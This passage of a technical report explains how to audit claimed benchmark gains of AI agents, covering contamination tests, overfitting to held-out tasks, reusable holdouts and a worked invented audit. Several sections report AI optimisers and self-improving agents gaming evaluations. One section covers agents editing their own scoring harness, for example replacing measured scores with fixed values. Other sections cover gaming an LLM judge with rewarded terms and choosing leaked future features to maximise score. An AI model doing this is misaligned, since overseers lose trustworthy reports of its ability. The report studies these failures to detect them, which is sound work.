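These figures come from test sets in which half of the tasks had leaked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, precision and recall were both 89%, which implies that CGMIA wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean tasks. If only 50 of 1,000 tasks had leaked, then at the same error rates CGMIA would flag about 45 of the leaked tasks and about 105 of the 950 clean ones, so only 30% of its flags would be right.

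Leakage from ordinary training may also be harder to detect than in this experiment, where the models trained on the tasks for 20 rounds. In a more realistic check, CGMIA identified over 65% of 108 APPS benchmark problems that researchers already knew were in StarCoder's training data. Without the false-alarm rate, however, readers can't judge how likely it is that a problem CGMIA flags was really in the training data.

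Simpler methods use only perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, and assume that memorised text is unusually predictable. Common code is also predictable, though, and Zhao and colleagues put the accuracy of one such method, DetectLeak, at about 40 to 50%, no better than guessing. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a survey by Fu and colleagues in which membership inference methods could also perform like random guessing on data from a model's original training.

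### What rewording a question can miss

CleanScore compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on two reworded versions of each question, which keep the same numbers, facts and answer. A model that has memorised the published wording should do better on the originals.

Rewording can also make a question harder by accident. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng, who found a gap of about 21 points on one benchmark, HellaSwag, for models that had not been contaminated. CleanScore therefore includes negative controls, questions that have never been public and that have gone through the same rewording. The model cannot have memorised those, so a gap on them reflects the rewording or chance. The estimate is

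exposure effect = gap on the benchmark − gap on the controls,

with an allowance, set at 2 points in the main analysis, because rewording may affect the two sets differently.

The audit tested five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. It found no sign of exposure in any of the ten model-benchmark pairs. But the control sets had only 60 and 40 questions, which made the estimates imprecise. In simulations, the audit's rule for reporting exposure detected a real 10-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, so the negative result is weak evidence against exposure.

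Opoku and Banahene then deliberately fine-tuned four small models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions, repeating the training four times per model, and used another 100 questions for comparison. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on reworded versions the models had never seen, both relative to the comparison questions. A paraphrase test measures only the 6-point difference between these gains, so it missed an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval, 50% to 113%).

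On ARC, the test detected none of the contamination. ARC questions are multiple choice, and the reworded versions changed the question but kept the options. One model was trained on 100 questions, each followed by the text of the correct option, so it could recognise that text even when the question was reworded.

| Version of the question | Gain from deliberate exposure |
|---|---|
| Original | 49 pp |
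| Question reworded, options unchanged | 51 pp |
| Question and options reworded | 24 pp |

The gap between the first two rows is −2 points, which would give an auditor no reason for suspicion. Rewording the options as well removed part of the effect, but about 20 points remained on average over four training runs. The same training without the leaked questions changed none of the three figures by more than 2 points, so the fine-tuning procedure alone cannot explain them.

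Training on leaked questions doesn't always raise a score. In an earlier attempt, the leaked questions ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scorer compared the probabilities of the option texts. The model learned to favour the first option, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. These experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and a high concentration of leaked questions, and the ARC results come from a single model. The experiments show what a paraphrase test can miss, but they don't measure how much it misses in a large commercial model.

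Changing what a task requires is a stronger test than changing its wording. Lo and Lo (2026) did this with 89 programming tasks in MaxxBench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated the test and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks may simply be harder, which the drops alone cannot rule out. Comparing the two models partly avoids this problem. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points, so most of it remained.

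### Similar tasks from outside the benchmark

An auditor can also compare a model's performance on the benchmark with its performance on similar tasks outside it. Two groups did this for SWE-bench Verified by giving models a bug report, but none of the project's code, and asking which files would have to change to fix the bug. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, Liang and colleagues found accuracies of 60 to 76% on SWE-bench Verified but consistently below 53% on projects outside it.

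Prathifkumar and colleagues found larger gaps. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, another collection of bug reports, and SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new ones. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it saw only the bug report:

| Benchmark | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% |
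| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

They conclude that the benchmark was probably in the training data, because they consider the task "logically impossible to solve" from so little information. However, part of the gap arises simply because naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. On BeetleBox, the model named some but not all of the files in 31% of cases, compared with 8% on SWE-bench Verified, so BeetleBox probably has many more of these fixes. The last column is less sensitive to this problem, and the gap there is 30 points instead of 53. When the model also received a list of the project's files, it named at least one correct file more often on the January tasks from SWE-rebench (87.2%) than on SWE-bench Verified (83.6%).

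Yang and colleagues used matched controls to remove such differences. They selected 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and paired 199 of them with another bug fix from the same project, completed within a year of the original. The two fixes in each pair could differ by at most one changed file, and the two reports by at most 200 words.

A correct file name or path appeared in 31.7% of the benchmark's bug reports and 28.6% of the controls, so a model could often find the answer in the report itself. Yang and colleagues removed every pair in which either report contained a correct name or path. They also removed one pair because both reports described the same problem, which left 100 pairs. The models could name up to three files, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

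| Model | Benchmark | Matched controls | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0% | 61.0% | +10.0 pp | −3 to +23 pp |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.0% | 57.0% | +7.0 pp | −7 to +21 pp |

Both intervals include zero, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a substantial one. Judging by the width of GPT-4.1's interval, a study would need about 345 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Since screening removed half of the pairs, it would have to start with nearly 700, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

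In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the key lines of the actual fix. The scorer found exact matches in only 3 of 168 outputs. Two of the researchers read a sample of the outputs and judged that five contained specific parts of the real fix. The scorer had detected only one of these five, and both of its detections for DeepSeek were wrong. The team had decided before seeing the results to draw no conclusion unless the scorer passed such a check, so they left the question open. Without the check, the low count could have looked like evidence that the models rarely remember fixes.

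The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they compare the benchmark with different things. Both of the earlier groups used tasks from other projects. A model trained on a lot of text about Django, a popular web framework in SWE-bench, will find the right Django file more often even if that fix wasn't in its training data. Comparing tasks within the same project largely cancels out this familiarity. Matching also removes most of the difference in the number of changed files, and the screening removes reports that contain the answer. The studies also used different models and scoring rules, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

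The matched study could also understate exposure. Its control tasks were public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen those fixes too, which would raise both scores in a pair and leave no gap. The newer SWE-rebench tasks are less likely to have this problem, but they are a poorer match in other ways. People also selected the SWE-bench Verified reports for clarity, which could make the files easier to find even without exposure. The large gaps are therefore good reason to suspect leakage, but they don't provide a good estimate of its size.

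Comparing the old and new models on both the benchmark and the matched controls shows how much of a suspicious gain is specific to the benchmark. If the new model gains 30 points on the benchmark and 27 on well-matched controls, only about 3 points are specific to the benchmark. If it gains just 5 on the controls, leakage is a serious possibility, although tuning to the benchmark could produce the same result. The controls need working environments and tests before an agent can attempt them. Asking a model just to name the file that needs fixing avoids that work, but finding the right file is only the first step in fixing a bug, so a 10-point gap in file-finding accuracy need not mean a 10-point gap in the benchmark score.

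## Tuning to the held-out tasks

When developers use a benchmark's held-out tasks to decide how to change an agent, the agent can improve more on that benchmark than on well-matched controls, even if none of those tasks were in its training data.

### How held-out tasks stop being held out

A team that publishes the best of many held-out scores has used its held-out tasks as validation tasks. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this selection biases the final estimate even if the model never learns from the data, so researchers who choose among prompts need separate data for the evaluation.

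A developer learns far more from reading the failed tasks than from seeing a score. After seeing the agent fail a question about leap years, the developer may add a line about them to the prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, suggests asking whether such a rule would still be correct if somebody replaced every case in the test set. The leap-year line would be, and it may help users. But it will raise the score more on these tasks than on new ones, because the developer chose it to fix a failure on these tasks.

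An automated improver that can see the held-out scores will keep the versions that happen to do well on those tasks. If it can read the failures, it can write a rule for each one.

### How much the best of K versions gains from luck

Suppose K versions of an agent are equally good, and their scores vary independently around the same true value with standard deviation σ. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of many scores is almost always too high. For large K, it exceeds the true value by about

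σ√(2 ln K).

If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that a version's score exceeds its true value by at least t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among K versions, about K·e^(−t²/2) do so, and this number drops to one when t = √(2 ln K). The approximation is too high for the values of K developers usually have, as the table shows.

| Versions K | Exact excess | √(2 ln K) | Exact excess if σ = 4.5 pp |
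|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ | 4.6 pp |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ | 8.0 pp |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 11.3 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 14.6 pp |

The last column uses the largest σ that Zeng and colleagues measured by testing the same artifact repeatedly. Even with that σ, a gain of 30 pp from luck alone would require choosing among more than a billion versions.

In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard statistical result to separate the real part from luck. If the true quality of the versions has standard deviation s and their independent errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is s²/(s² + e²). With s at 3 pp, e at 4 pp and 100 versions, the winner leads the average by about 12.5 pp, of which 4.5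 pp are real and 8.0 pp are luck. Errors that all versions share, such as those from an easy test set, don't affect which version wins.

The same effect makes the top score on a public leaderboard too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models on each sample. They measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the average gap down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, about 0.9 pp too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 pp. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 pp.

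These corrections matter for new records but are far too small to explain a gain of 30 percentage points. They could also be too low, because the method uses only leaderboard entries, not the versions developers discarded before submitting.

### Rerunning on the same tasks and testing on fresh ones

A version can win because it had a lucky run or because it suits these particular tasks, neither of which reflects its general ability. Rerunning the chosen version on the same tasks removes the effect of luck on average, but only fresh tasks remove the advantage of suiting the original ones.

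In an invented example, a team picks the best of 40 versions. The baseline scores 50% in every test.

| Test of the chosen version | Score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 62% | 12 pp |
| Average of many reruns, same tasks | 56% | 6 pp |
| Fresh tasks | 52% | 2 pp |

Of the original 12-percentage-point gain, 6 points came from a lucky run, 4 from a good fit with the test tasks, and 2 from an improvement that carries over to new tasks. An auditor has to run the baseline on the fresh tasks too, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

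A version can fit the held-out tasks well even if nobody has read them. If two versions give different results on a share v of tasks, the difference between their scores on a test of n tasks has a standard deviation of about √(v/n) from the random choice of tasks alone. With v at 10%, this is 7.9 percentage points for 16 tasks and 2.0 for 256. Variation between reruns adds to this.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of this tuning in experiments where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on the same small set of tasks. The researchers then scored the final instructions on 600 tasks that the search had never used. They had fixed the design and hypotheses in advance. With 16 selection tasks, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than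 on the unused ones, and with 256 the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of the gap probably came from which tasks were in the set, so a rerun on the same 16 tasks would not have removed it.

They also ran GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method from the earlier repair experiments, with 16 validation tasks:

| Benchmark | Gain on the 16 validation tasks | Gain on 600 unused tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 pp | 19.2 pp |
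| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 pp | 1.2 pp |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 pp | −0.9 pp |

With 256 validation tasks, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The comparison shows how wrong a team could be if it let GEPA choose prompts by their scores on a small held-out set and then reported those scores. It is not evidence against the gains GEPA's developers published, because they reported results on separate test sets.

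A modest number of fresh tasks is enough to expose a large false gain. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused tasks, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, and the average bias disappeared. An error of that size would let an auditor distinguish a gain of 30 points from no gain, but not a gain of 3 points. They estimate that a few hundred tasks are needed to detect gains of a few points.

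If no fresh tasks are available, repeating the selection may give an estimate of its effect. SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), repeatedly splits the existing items, applies the selection procedure and scores the result on items held out from it. In one comparison on mathematics questions, its average error was less than 0.1 percentage points at each of four search budgets. SIREN only works if a program can repeat the selection procedure, so it can't be used when a developer read the failures and edited the prompt by hand.

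### Limiting what a test set reveals

Two proposals from 2015 would let developers use a test set many times by restricting what they learn from it. The restriction matters most when each new version depends on earlier scores. If a team fixes k versions before seeing any scores, the largest error grows only with √(ln k). But a participant who sees each score can learn a little about the hidden answers from it, and can combine these hints to do much better than by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can then grow with √k. For 100 submissions, √(ln k) is about 2 and √k is 10.

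The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares each version's scores on the training and held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, the developer receives the training score and learns almost nothing new about the held-out data.
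2. If they differ by more, the developer receives the held-out score with random noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a version scores 70% in training and 69% on the held-out tasks, the developer gets the answer 70%. If it scores 85% in training and 70% on the held-out tasks, the developer gets an answer near 70% and can tell that the version has overfitted.

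The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any single held-out example. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any sequence of answers by at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(λn), B is the budget, λ is the scale of the noise, and n is the number of held-out examples. With a budget of 10 and noise of 1 percentage point (λ = 0.01), 10,000 examples give ε = 0.2, so changing one example makes any sequence at most about 22% more likely. With the 281 held-out tasks in the SpreadsheetBench experiments, ε is about 7 and the limit is a factor of more than 1,000, which is too loose to guarantee much.

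Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 60%, a submission that scores 61% still gets 60%. One that scores 62.7% gets 62%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin. Small lucky improvements therefore don't change the published score, so the participant can't use them to guide later submissions.

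The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (ln k / n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions. This grows far more slowly with k than √k, but the bound is weak for a small benchmark. For 100 submissions and 281 tasks, the expression equals about 0.25, or 25 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. The bound also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

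These worst cases may be rare in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was very close to the original, and there had been little overfitting to correct. But both methods assume that developers see only scores, so they offer no protection if developers can also read the agent's transcripts on the held-out tasks.

### Nine training cases and two held-out ones

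Wahi describes a system that improves prompts while hiding the held-out cases from the models that write the prompts. One model diagnoses the failed training cases, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent applies the change and records the pass rate on the held-out cases, but doesn't share any details of the failures. It splits the cases into training and held-out sets once, at the start.

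The largest test used 100 contract-editing cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence and calls this the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation.

The held-out gain is a net change of two cases (2/19 = 10.5%), compared with nine in training (9/81 = 11.1%). With 19 cases, the gain can only be a multiple of 5.3 points, so 10.5 is the closest it could have come to 11.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. One case fewer would have made the gain 5.3 points, and one more 15.8. Even if two cases changed from fail to pass and none changed back, this would happen by chance one time in four if each changed case were equally likely to go either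 way.

A larger held-out set would not rule out a shared grading fault. A language model judged all 100 cases, so a prompt tuned to the judge's preferences would have scored higher on both parts. Wahi saw this in another test, where an optimiser added terms the judge rewarded to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened in contract editing, but similar gains on both parts don't rule it out. A contract expert could check by reading the eleven or more cases that newly passed.

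Another of Wahi's examples shows a clearer failure to generalise. The team tuned a code-quality judge on 15 software projects until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. Some of the difference may come from the reference scores themselves, because senior engineers had scored 15 of the projects and a model had scored the rest.

### Splits that share a weakness

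Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how much a conventional held-out set can reveal about reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training tasks and another directly on its test tasks, then scored both on the test tasks. Their "Oracle Performance Gap" is the second copy's advantage as a share of its score. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks:

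| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training tasks | Trained on test tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |

The table leaves out a fourth benchmark, HeadQA, because its reported scores before training are identical to those reported elsewhere for a different model version, which suggests a copying error.

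Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test tasks are so similar that the usual split can no longer separate general ability from fitting the benchmark. A more favourable explanation is that this kind of training may be bad at memorising individual answers, in which case the model learned something that applies to every task from that source. Either way, a gain on held-out tasks from the same source doesn't show how far the improvement extends beyond that source.

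In further tests, Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on problems of a single difficulty level. The models' average scores over all levels were nearly equal, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. An auditor can look for such weaknesses by reporting the gain separately for each difficulty level and by adding tasks from a different source.

Even with a carefully sealed test set, an agent can build a model that relies on information unavailable at the time of a real prediction. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and must choose which items of the patient's record to use. Some items, such as the total length of stay, improve the validation score but would be useless in a hospital because they don't exist yet when the prediction is made. Agents built on DeepSeek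 V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose such items in 10 of 10 runs each when told only to maximise the score, and in 0 of 10 when told to predict at admission and use no later information. With only ten runs, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

A simple search program with no language model also chose the invalid items, so the behaviour doesn't require intent to cheat. Bao and colleagues kept the patients in the final test separate from all the others and used that test only once. This protects against tuning to the test patients but doesn't expose the invalid items, because the test patients' records contain them too. The researchers detected the invalid items by checking when each item became available.

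The task is synthetic, and clinical experts have not yet validated the audit rules. The results also depend on the model. An earlier DeepSeek model used invalid items in 9 of 10 older runs despite the instruction, though the full records of those runs are missing.

Scoring the held-out tasks with a better grader is one way to avoid a shared weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that did this, with hypotheses and success criteria fixed in advance. The experiment trained small models on 250 short Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, which number about three per task and accept some wrong programs. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both groups were then scored on held-out tasks using the larger kind of test set.

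The group with the weaker tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The 95% upper limit on that deficit was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. So the extra reward came with no measurable gain in ability and no large loss.

The models had not learned to exploit the weak tests during training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests was about as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Because the fault affected the models about equally before and after training, it would have created little or no false gain. The experiment trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, could still learn to exploit such faults.

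### Improvers that can change their own evaluation

Some self-improving agents rewrite their own scaffold, which may include the code that runs tests, records scores or chooses the next version. A held-out set offers little protection if the agent can change the scoring code.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review the published records of five systems for changes that broke a rule of sound evaluation or record-keeping, such as replacing a measured score with a fixed value. A change counted regardless of whether the agent meant to cheat or whether the change raised its score.

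| System | Iterations with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

ScientistOne is a research agent that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own scaffold. The percentages also cover more than changes to the evaluation. Findings about the scoring code made up 59% of the total for HyperAgents and 38% for AFlow, while problems in ADAS were most often in the code that runs the agent.

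The auditor's errors make these rates uncertain. In a test with planted changes, Luna found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contains ten harmless changes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the high rates for systems that make many changes at once could still be considerably overstated. Luna was also much worse at classifying a harmful change than at finding one, so the breakdown by type is rough.

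The final best agents in HyperAgents and DGM still contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged changes, respectively, some from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. An auditor who reviews only the latest change could therefore miss the one that affected the score.

An improver can also benefit from a faulty evaluator without changing it. In one of Wahi's early experiments, an optimiser was supposed to improve the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The parser could no longer read the model's answers and silently recorded a 3 for each of them. Since 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken instructions as the best version. Counting unreadable answers as failures would have prevented this, but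 keeping the scoring code where the improver can't edit it would not have.

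## In what order to run the checks, with a worked example

An auditor can regrade saved outputs in an afternoon, but a rerun may take hundreds of agent runs, and testing on fresh tasks requires someone to write them. The checks also depend on each other. A sealed rerun scored by a faulty grader still contains the grader's error, and fresh tasks no longer provide an independent test once someone uses them to revise the agent. The order below is a synthesis of the studies described so far, not an established protocol.

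### Nine checks

| Check | The gain stands for now if | The gain shrinks if | The auditor goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop tuning and save all outputs | Both agents' outputs are complete | (No score changes here) | One agent's outputs are missing |
| 2. Rerun both agents with equal settings | It repeats | Luck or unequal settings produced part of it | The old agent scores far from its published result |
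| 3. Plot the change on each task | (No pattern can clear it) | (No pattern can reduce it) | Only long tasks improve, which suggests unequal time limits |
| 4. Read a random sample of changed marks | The old answers were wrong and the new ones are right | Many pairs contain the same answer in two forms | Readers can't agree which answers are right |
| 5. Regrade the same outputs and run control submissions | It survives a grader that marks the controls correctly | The corrected gain is smaller | A control gets the wrong mark |
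| 6. Review transcripts and do a sealed rerun | Both agents lose equally little | The new agent loses more than the old one | Scores also fall on tasks without a lookup |
| 7. Test a one-sentence explanation | The sentence recovers little, or teaches the tested skill | (The claim narrows to that one instruction) | The sentence is about answer format or a giveaway |
| 8. Check exposure, if the weights changed | It is as large on matched controls | It is smaller on the controls | There are too few controls to tell |
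| 9. Score fresh tasks once | The interval excludes zero | It is clearly smaller than on the old tasks | The interval is too wide, so the test needs more new tasks |

If developers revise the agent during the audit, the score being audited no longer describes the agent they have. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep the full logs of the tested model and of any model that judged it. They should also record the model version, provider, code version and every setting. The guidance mainly covers tests without tools, but most of this advice also applies to agents.

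The provider matters in the rerun because two companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. The International Network suggests trying a few tasks first and comparing the scores with published ones. Repeating the test can erase a moderate gain. Zeng and colleagues retested every version of the agent from eight GEPA and eight SkillOpt-Lite searches on Terminal-Bench. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points on the searches' own validation scores, which came from one attempt per task. With eight attempts per task, the gains on the same tasks were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

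Reruns can take a lot of compute. In the same study, testing one version eight times on the 53 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks took 424 agent runs. A team whose saved outputs already come from equal settings can therefore read and regrade them before doing the rerun.

Plotting takes very little effort and helps the auditor decide what to read. On tasks with partial credit, it also helps to look for many attempts with exactly the same score. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes audits of 147 training environments, reports that such a cluster usually means a constant answer earns that score. Its auditors also reconstructed the agent's submissions from the three best attempts in each environment and checked what those submissions did.

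Reading logs comes before regrading because the auditor has to know what the grader gets wrong to repair it. A random sample lets the auditor estimate how much of the gain is false, but a targeted sample may work better for finding unknown faults. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

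In the transcript review, a possible shortcut and a false score are different findings. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) records separately whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score overstated the agent's ability as a result. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in conversation with users, rejects a score only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict. The paper estimates that updating its review rules takes about one person-day per batch of evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends first counting how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failed attempts. If nearly all the shortcuts are in failed attempts, they can't have raised the score much.

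The one-sentence test comes late because its result is ambiguous unless the grader is sound. Matched controls are needed only when the weights changed, and even then the auditor can skip them if the fresh tasks are newer than the new model's training data. Such tasks remove the effects of both exposure and tuning, but they can't show which one inflated the old score.

### An invented audit

A company rewrites the prompt of an agent that answers questions about financial reports, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On three held-out sets of 200 tasks, the scores rise from 40, 44 and 38% to 64, 66 and 61%, a mean gain of 23 percentage points. The company stops tuning, saves all the outputs and reruns both versions of the agent with the same provider and limits, and the gain repeats.

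The gain is large and uniform, but all three sets use the same parser, so their agreement is weak evidence that the parser works. The plot looks suspicious because the new scores are 1.5 to 1.6 times the old ones on every set, and the old agent gets only about 70% even on the easiest questions.

Two readers then examine 60 randomly chosen tasks whose marks changed, nearly all of them from fail to pass. In 45 of them (75%, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 84%), the old and new agents had given the same answer in different formats. The readers therefore expect roughly 14 to 19 of the 23 points gained to be false.

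The auditors repair the parser, test it on control submissions and regrade the saved outputs of both agents. They also review the transcripts and rerun the evaluation after closing the known routes to the answers.

| Evaluation | Old agent | New agent | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 40, 44, 38% | 64, 66, 61% | 23.0 pp |
| Same outputs, regraded | 58, 61, 56% | 65, 67, 62% | 6.3 pp |
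| Sealed rerun, repaired grader | 57, 60, 55% | 62, 64, 59% | 4.3 pp |
| Fresh tasks, sealed, repaired grader | | | 3 pp (95% interval, −2 to +8) |

Regrading removes 16.7 points from the gain, as the reading had suggested. The old parser had credited about 70% of the old agent's correct answers and 98% of the new agent's. The repaired baseline still leaves more than 40 points of headroom, so comparing the original gain with the headroom would not have exposed the parser's fault.

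Sealing removes another 2 points. A change that small could be chance, but the auditors attribute it to lookup because, in the transcripts, the new agent had used a leaked answer in 22 of its passes and the old agent in 8. In the sealed rerun, the new agent has 18 fewer passes and the old agent 6 fewer, so some of the passes with a leaked answer probably didn't depend on it.

Next, the auditors copy only the line about answer format from the new prompt into the old one. With the original parser, the old agent now scores about 57%, which recovers 72% of the reported gain. With the repaired parser, the line doesn't raise the score, so it can't explain the remaining 4.3 points. They skip the exposure check because both agents use the same weights.

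Finally, they score both agents once on 300 fresh tasks. The gain is 3 points, with an interval from −2 to +8, which rules out a gain near 23 points but is compatible with both 4.3 and zero. The difference between 4.3 and 3 is well within the uncertainty, so it is not evidence of tuning. If the two agents get different marks on about a fifth of the tasks, the company would need about 840 fresh tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.3 points.

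The company can justify this claim: "With corrected grading and no access to leaked answers, the new prompt scored about 4 percentage points higher on our three original test sets. On 300 fresh tasks it scored 3 points higher (95% interval, −2 to +8), which is too uncertain to establish an improvement on new tasks." It can add that the original parser could read far more of the new agent's correct answers, which is useful to a customer whose software expects the same format. The company cannot claim a 23-point improvement in answering questions, but the audit doesn't show that the new prompt is useless.

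### The bias of auditing only some results

People tend to look for faults when a result disappoints or surprises them. Canedo and Chethan, for example, began looking for leaks when two arms of their recipe experiment tied, which could have reversed their main conclusion.

Where an auditor starts looking also affects which faults they find. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, starting with tasks on which all agents together succeeded less than 5% of the time and stronger agents tended to do worse. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 over 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The researchers checked the tasks by hand, so the errors may all be real, but starting with failures mainly reveals faults that lower scores. Zhu and colleagues had already found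 undeserved passes in the same part of the benchmark by running an empty agent. Searching for such passes might have lowered some of the scores on the remaining 25 tasks.

Selective auditing can bias a team's results even if every correction is right. Suppose a team tests 100 changes that make no difference to the agent. Scoring faults add 20 points to ten of the results and subtract 20 from another ten, so the average gain is zero. If the team audits only the disappointing results, it corrects the ten false losses and keeps the ten false gains, and the average becomes +2 points. If it audits only the impressive ones, the average becomes −2. Auditors introduce a similar bias when they stop at the first answer they like. In the invented case, stopping after the regrade would have left a gain of 6.3 points.

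Deciding in advance which results to audit removes much of this bias. A team could audit every change of more than 10 points in either direction and a random tenth of the rest, and list the checks it will complete each time. The International Network describes a stricter version for whole evaluations called preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model.

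Each check also has to cover both agents. If the company in the example had regraded only the new agent's outputs, the measured gain would have risen from 23 to 24 points. If it had then sealed only the new agent's rerun and compared the result with the old agent's regraded score, the measured gain would have been 3.3 points instead of 4.3.

Blinded reading keeps the reader's hopes from influencing the judgement. The reader receives the question, the reference answer and the two agents' answers in random order, without the marks they received. Format can still reveal which agent wrote which answer, so the auditors should first put the answers into a common form where possible. They need the original form only later, when they decide whether the agent broke a stated rule.

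Experts disagree about how much a transcript reviewer should see. Kirgis and colleagues hid the marks from the language models that judged whether an answer deserved to pass. CAISI gave its reviewers the marks because they had struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. The two reviews had different purposes. In an audit of a gain, hiding which agent is new matters more than hiding the marks, and a reviewer who needs the mark to recognise a shortcut can still have it.

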